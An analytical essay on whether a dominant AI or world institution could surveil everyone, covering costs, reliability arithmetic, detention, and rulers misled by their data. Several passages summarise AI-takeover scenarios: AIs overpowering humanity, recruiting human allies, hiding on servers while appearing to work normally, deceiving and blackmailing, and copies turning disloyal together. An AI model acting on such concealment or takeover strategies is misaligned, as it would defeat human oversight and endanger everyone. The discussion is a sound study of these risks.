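Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a reason to take the idea of a dominant AI seriously. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AIs about as capable as humans could overpower humanity if they were very numerous.

Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky used a set of published estimates to calculate that, if the first human-level AI appeared around 2036, whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, and perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run still more copies.

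Karnofsky thinks that if these AIs worked together against humanity, they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. People might try to switch off the servers, but the AIs could first recruit human allies to rent property for them, or prepare while pretending to do ordinary work. He leaves open why AIs would want to do this, and calls his account of how they would avoid shutdown speculative. His argument about how many AIs could run at once is stronger than his account of the takeover, because it depends only on running costs being low compared with training costs.

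By the same numbers, AI could staff a surveillance system. If 400 million copies watched 8 billion people, there would be one copy for every 20 people, nine times the Stasi's ratio of employees to inhabitants.

### What it would cost

Bostrom says that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year, though he does not estimate what his system would actually cost. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion. That was roughly 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), and below 1% only at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries and put world output at around $135 trillion. Growth and inflation have since brought the share at market exchange rates just under 1% as well.

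He adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing crime. But $140 a year is only 1.6 cents an hour, which would have to cover the tag, data connection, storage and analysis.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start from the 2022 price of computing, when it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. Together, those chips probably did at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, one human-level watcher would cost $87,600 a year, and 8 billion would cost about $700 trillion. The price would have to fall 700-fold for the total to fall to 1% of a $100 trillion economy.

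Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. A 700-fold fall would take about 37 years at the slow rate and 12 at the fast one. Rental prices initially fell at roughly the slow rate. In 2025 companies charged about $2 to $3 an hour for Nvidia's newer H100 chip, and two or three of those can do the work of eight A100s. Running the watcher would therefore have cost roughly $5 to $8 an hour, and the price still had to fall by a factor of several hundred.

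Electricity would be a problem too. Eight A100s draw about 3.2 kilowatts, so 8 billion sets would need about 26 terawatts, around seven times the world's average electricity generation. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics does not rule out much more efficient systems, but none exist yet.

A sensible design would have a simple program watch people most of the time and refer anything unusual to a human-level AI. If the institution spent 1% of a $100 trillion economy, or $125 per person per year, it could buy twelve and a half hours of human-level attention for each person at $10 an hour, which is about two minutes a day. This is Taipale's staged filtering again, and it has the same weakness, because the human-level AI never examines what the simple program overlooks.

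Words are much cheaper to check than video. If a person speaks 16,000 words a day, they produce nearly 8 million tokens a year (AI companies charge by the token, which is about three quarters of a word). In late 2025 one of the best models could read a million tokens for about $5. Reading everything one person said in a year would have cost about $40, and doing so for everyone in the world would have cost about $310 billion. Microphones, transcription and the model's reasoning would cost extra, but a rich government could already afford this for its own population. A dominant AI might have a far larger economy to pay for monitoring the rest of the world.

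### How reliable it would have to be

If one person in a million would cause mass destruction, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Suppose each makes one attempt and has a chance *s* of slipping through. The chance of stopping all *N* of them is

$$P=(1-s)^N\approx e^{-Ns}$$

| Chance that each attacker slips through | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of stopping everyone |
|---|---|---|
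| 1 in 100 | 80 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1 in 800,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

A security service that stopped 99% of terrorist attacks would be extraordinarily good. But if 8,000 people tried to cause a catastrophe every year, stopping 99% of them would still allow 80 catastrophes a year. A 99% chance of getting through a century without any would require each attempt to have no more than about a one-in-80-million chance of success.

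The figure of 8,000 is a guess, and many of those people might be too disorganised to carry out even an easy attack. If only 80 were capable of it, each could have a one-in-8,000 chance of evading surveillance, which is still a very demanding standard.

It would be hard to show that any system met this standard. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attacker in 800,000 gets through, testers would need about 2.4 million realistic trials without a miss. AI could simulate that many plots, but real plotters might behave differently. Airlines have achieved comparable reliability, with roughly one fatal accident in several million flights, by learning from decades of crashes. Finnveden and colleagues also expect their institution to learn from each mistake it notices, but it could not learn from one that destroyed it.

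The requirement is much looser if a weapon takes several people to build. Suppose the 8,000 attackers have to work in 1,600 groups of five, and catching any one member stops the group. If the members' chances of escaping detection are independent, each could have a 9% chance and the system would still have a 99% chance of stopping every group. But members of a group tend to escape or get caught together, so the allowable chance is lower than 9%. Even so, making a weapon harder to build alone could do more good than a large improvement in surveillance.

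Bostrom suggests several measures of this kind, including closer tracking of laboratory equipment, background checks on staff, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. They are less intrusive than freedom tags but would not help against easy nukes, because the ingredients would already be in every home.

Groups that can do only local harm would not threaten a dominant AI even if some of their attacks succeeded, though those attacks would be tragic for the victims. If 8,000 such attackers tried each year and 1% succeeded, there would be 80 attacks worldwide, compared with thousands of terrorist attacks a year now.

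Preventive detention could partly compensate for failures to detect plotters. Bostrom thinks that if nuclear weapons were easy to make and had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean detaining 800,000 innocent people, or one in 10,000 of the world's population. That is far smaller than the share of Xinjiang's population that China interned.

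He also mentions detaining anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting such an attack. The average person's chance would be one in a million, so to exceed 1%, a person would have to show signs about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among everyone else. Current forecasts of individual behavior are far less accurate than that. Many plotters would therefore stay below 1% until they began to prepare.

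### What the sensors would miss

Most of the covert groups in the historical cases would have had trouble hiding from freedom tags. Tags would have recorded Josef Kneifel making his bomb in Karl-Marx-Stadt and the members of 17 November loading their pistols. These groups' success is weak evidence against Bostrom's system because they relied on privacy that it would abolish.

Some preparations for an attack would still look innocent on camera. A person whose job involves dangerous materials may do nothing unusual until the last step, and stopping the attack then depends on a fast response. If the first clear sign comes ten minutes before the attack and a drone needs fifteen minutes to arrive, even perfect recordings will only help investigators afterwards.

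Bostrom's officers can also speak to the wearer immediately, which might stop someone who was hesitating but would not stop someone willing to die. A dominant AI could do more by placing machines close to everyone, as in Amodei's drone scenario, although that would cost far more than a necklace.

### Adaptation and the choice of threshold

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the best recent case against AI surveillance. It argues that no improvement in technology will solve the central problem of choosing the score at which a person is treated as an opponent. If rulers set this threshold low, they punish many innocent people and provoke a backlash, and if they set it high, they miss real opponents. The paper argues that the problem persists because real opponents are rare, people learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and officials distort the data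 to please their superiors.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's pandemic Health Code, which rated people green, yellow or red and could confine those with a bad colour to their homes. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about a banking scandal. They think such arbitrary treatment helped cause the protests of November 2022, after which the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions.

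Better software can reduce both false positives and false negatives, though they are right that every threshold trades one for the other. More accurate software would also lower the error rates that go into the arithmetic of rare events, even if, as they write, no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic itself. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, a scan of a million people would flag about one innocent person. They also point out that human checks create a bottleneck, which AI could clear by doing the follow-up cheaply.

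Backlash matters less to a ruler who does not need the public's support, as their own account of Iran shows. Cameras failed to make women obey the headscarf law, and in January 2026 millions protested across the country. The government survived by using extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. A dominant AI would have at least as much force available.

People would also find it harder to adapt to Bostrom's system than to current ones. They can leave a phone at home now, but anyone without a tag would stand out immediately. They could still speak in code or keep quiet, and Anastasopoulos and Lian are probably right that software trained on last month's behaviour would keep falling behind as people changed what they did. That would help people hide what they think, but would be much less help in hiding a plan that needs months of visible work.

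### Small groups with their own AI

Amodei fears that terrorists could use powerful AI to cause far more destruction than they could alone. If AI replaced accomplices, the calculation above would again apply to individuals rather than groups of five, and the tolerable chance of escaping detection would drop from about 9% to one in 800,000.

People might also use AI to protect themselves from surveillance, and Anastasopoulos and Lian expect citizens to gain better digital tools over time. But Amodei argues that countermeasures against a dictator's AI would work only with comparably powerful AI, because defenders without it could not match the number or quality of the government's drones or outsmart its hackers. He adds that even if several autocracies held one another in check, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI themselves.

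This is convincing for an open contest, such as drones against drones, but less so for hiding. Kneifel had nothing like the Stasi's resources, but he did not need them because he only had to avoid attention. A small group needs only enough capability to carry out its own plan. However, overthrowing a dominant AI would be such an enormous task that the group would probably need AI of similar power.

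A dominant AI would therefore have reason to control the computers that can run such systems. Large data centres are easy to find, but a trained model is only a file, and a few people could hide a copy if it ran on modest equipment. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system would need in the future.

The hidden group might also consist of AI systems. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs conceal themselves on a company's servers while appearing to work normally. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an AI watcher might not understand what a more capable AI was doing. They suggest that the institution might have to keep its own AI at the forefront, possibly by banning any better systems.

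### Rulers misled by their own data

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could undermine the autocrats who rely on it, "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). Farrell (2023) explains how in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Officials manipulate figures that affect their careers, software trained on those figures repeats the errors, and few people dare to point them out. He describes the 2022 essay's arguments as plausible claims rather than established findings.

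The political scientist Eddie Yang then tested a similar idea. He scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. The posts contained little of the language people might use in a crisis, because users had learned to censor themselves. Adding more posts of the same kind barely improved the software, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly.

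Yang argues that more repression leaves less useful information for training AI, a problem Yang calls the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023). In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang adds that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not be enough to solve it.

Advisers can mislead a ruler too. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power worse for a dictator. The dictator then values loyalty in advisers more and competence less, and makes worse decisions. AI could remove this trade-off if it were both loyal and competent.

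Constant surveillance would make Yang's problem worse. People who wore freedom tags at home would have to guard their words there too, so even private conversation would reveal less about their opinions. A worldwide institution's only uncensored data would also be records from before it took power, because no free country would be left to supply more.

But faking an opinion is easier than hiding a weapons laboratory. The objection is therefore strong against Amodei's fear that AI could find every pocket of disloyalty, but much weaker against the proposal for an institution that only has to watch for weapons, rivals and rockets.

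### Surveillance that creates enemies

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković points out that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation is not fixed. He proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of them. He names this effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Surveillance meant to stop people who want to destroy civilisation could then produce more of them, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

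If surveillance doubled the number of attackers from 8,000 to 16,000, the reliability formula implies that the system would have to become twice as reliable to keep the world as safe as before. Each attacker could have only a one-in-1.6-million chance of getting past it.

A novel is weak evidence, and the historical cases conflict. Internment helped the IRA to recruit, while mass detention in Xinjiang left people with little opportunity to organise. But Bostrom is worried about attackers who need no organisation, so he can take less reassurance from Xinjiang than an ordinary dictatorship could.

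Bostrom suggests that surveillance could instead increase trust and reduce the need for harsh punishment. The East German evidence suggests that it reduces trust, although machines might do less damage than human informers did. Ćirković would rather have researchers map dangerous technologies in advance and governments work to prevent radicalisation. He presents both as additions to Bostrom's proposals, and neither would be reliable enough alone if easy nukes already existed.

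### A single point of failure

A system that watches everyone is very dangerous if the wrong people control it. Bostrom accepts that if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. He also discusses building the system and leaving it mostly switched off until an emergency, but warns that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism".

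One way to reduce the danger would be to require several independent bodies to agree before the system could operate, and to show each official only the information they needed. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, goes further and asks whether engineers could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while protecting people's freedoms. He thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most surveillance agencies have worked with little outside oversight. Nobody has yet designed such a system, and its guarantees would need someone strong enough to enforce them, who might not exist under a dominant AI.

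The system could also fail technically. Israel turned Tehran's cameras against the government that had installed them, and freedom tags would be a far more valuable target. A dominant AI would face no rival state, but one talented person might still find a flaw in the system.

Backup copies protect against fires and earthquakes, but not against a flaw that every copy shares. If 8 billion watchers run on the same model, a trick that fools one will probably fool them all. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds vote on important decisions. That would cancel out random errors, but today's models often make the same mistakes even when different companies build them. To guard against shared mistakes, an institution would need several very different designs, which would make it harder to ensure that all of them were loyal.

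### Which limits AI would remove

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, names war, resistance and failed successions as the forces that have brought down totalitarian states. It thinks advanced AI could weaken all three. Military dominance would remove foreign enemies, surveillance would suppress resistance, and an AI could go on pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator died. It roughly estimates a less than 1% chance that a totalitarian regime will entrench itself in this way over the next century or so, partly because it expects other people to resist. The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand.

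Amodei stresses that today's autocracies are also constrained by their need for people to carry out orders, because there is often a limit to how inhumane those people are willing to be. Several of the limits in the historical cases came from human labour or disloyalty, but others did not.

| What limited the watchers | Would cheap, loyal AI remove the limit? |
|---|---|
| The Stasi had too few people to read letters and listen to calls | Yes |
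| Commanders in Leipzig let the protesters march | Yes, if AI controlled the weapons |
| Exhausted officials in Xinjiang accepted any convenient answer | Yes |
| British and German handlers withheld reports to protect informers | Mostly, if it had enough other sources |
| Israeli officers dismissed an invasion plan they had read | Partly, since AI can also hold a false assumption |
| Nobody recorded what Kneifel was planning | Only with many more sensors |
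| Some attackers needed almost no preparation | No |

Past surveillance states are a poor guide to what a dominant AI could do, for the reasons in the first four rows. Those states had to pay, persuade or frighten huge numbers of people, any of whom could refuse, leak or stop trying.

But the answers in the table depend on the AI being loyal. Amodei himself writes that AI systems are unpredictable and have engaged in deception and even blackmail. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution with enough time could test its systems in thousands of simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of other goals. They think a high degree of transparency is more likely than not to be achievable, but that is far from certainty about a system that has to work for millions of years. Copies of the same AI could also all turn disloyal at once, whereas human disloyalty tends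 to be scattered among individuals, such as an informer or a hesitant commander.

Every government in the historical cases needed at least some of the people it watched, as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. AI would remove this limit too, and an institution that needed nobody could skip the search for covert groups and kill or confine the whole population. Finnveden and colleagues consider this far beyond what stability would require. Bostrom argues that a ruler with a reliable AI police force would have less reason to kill people, because the police could keep the ruler in power without killing. This assumes the police are reliable enough. If one person acting alone could destroy the world, a ruler who cared only about survival might decide that confining everyone was safer, unless the police could stop nearly every attempt.
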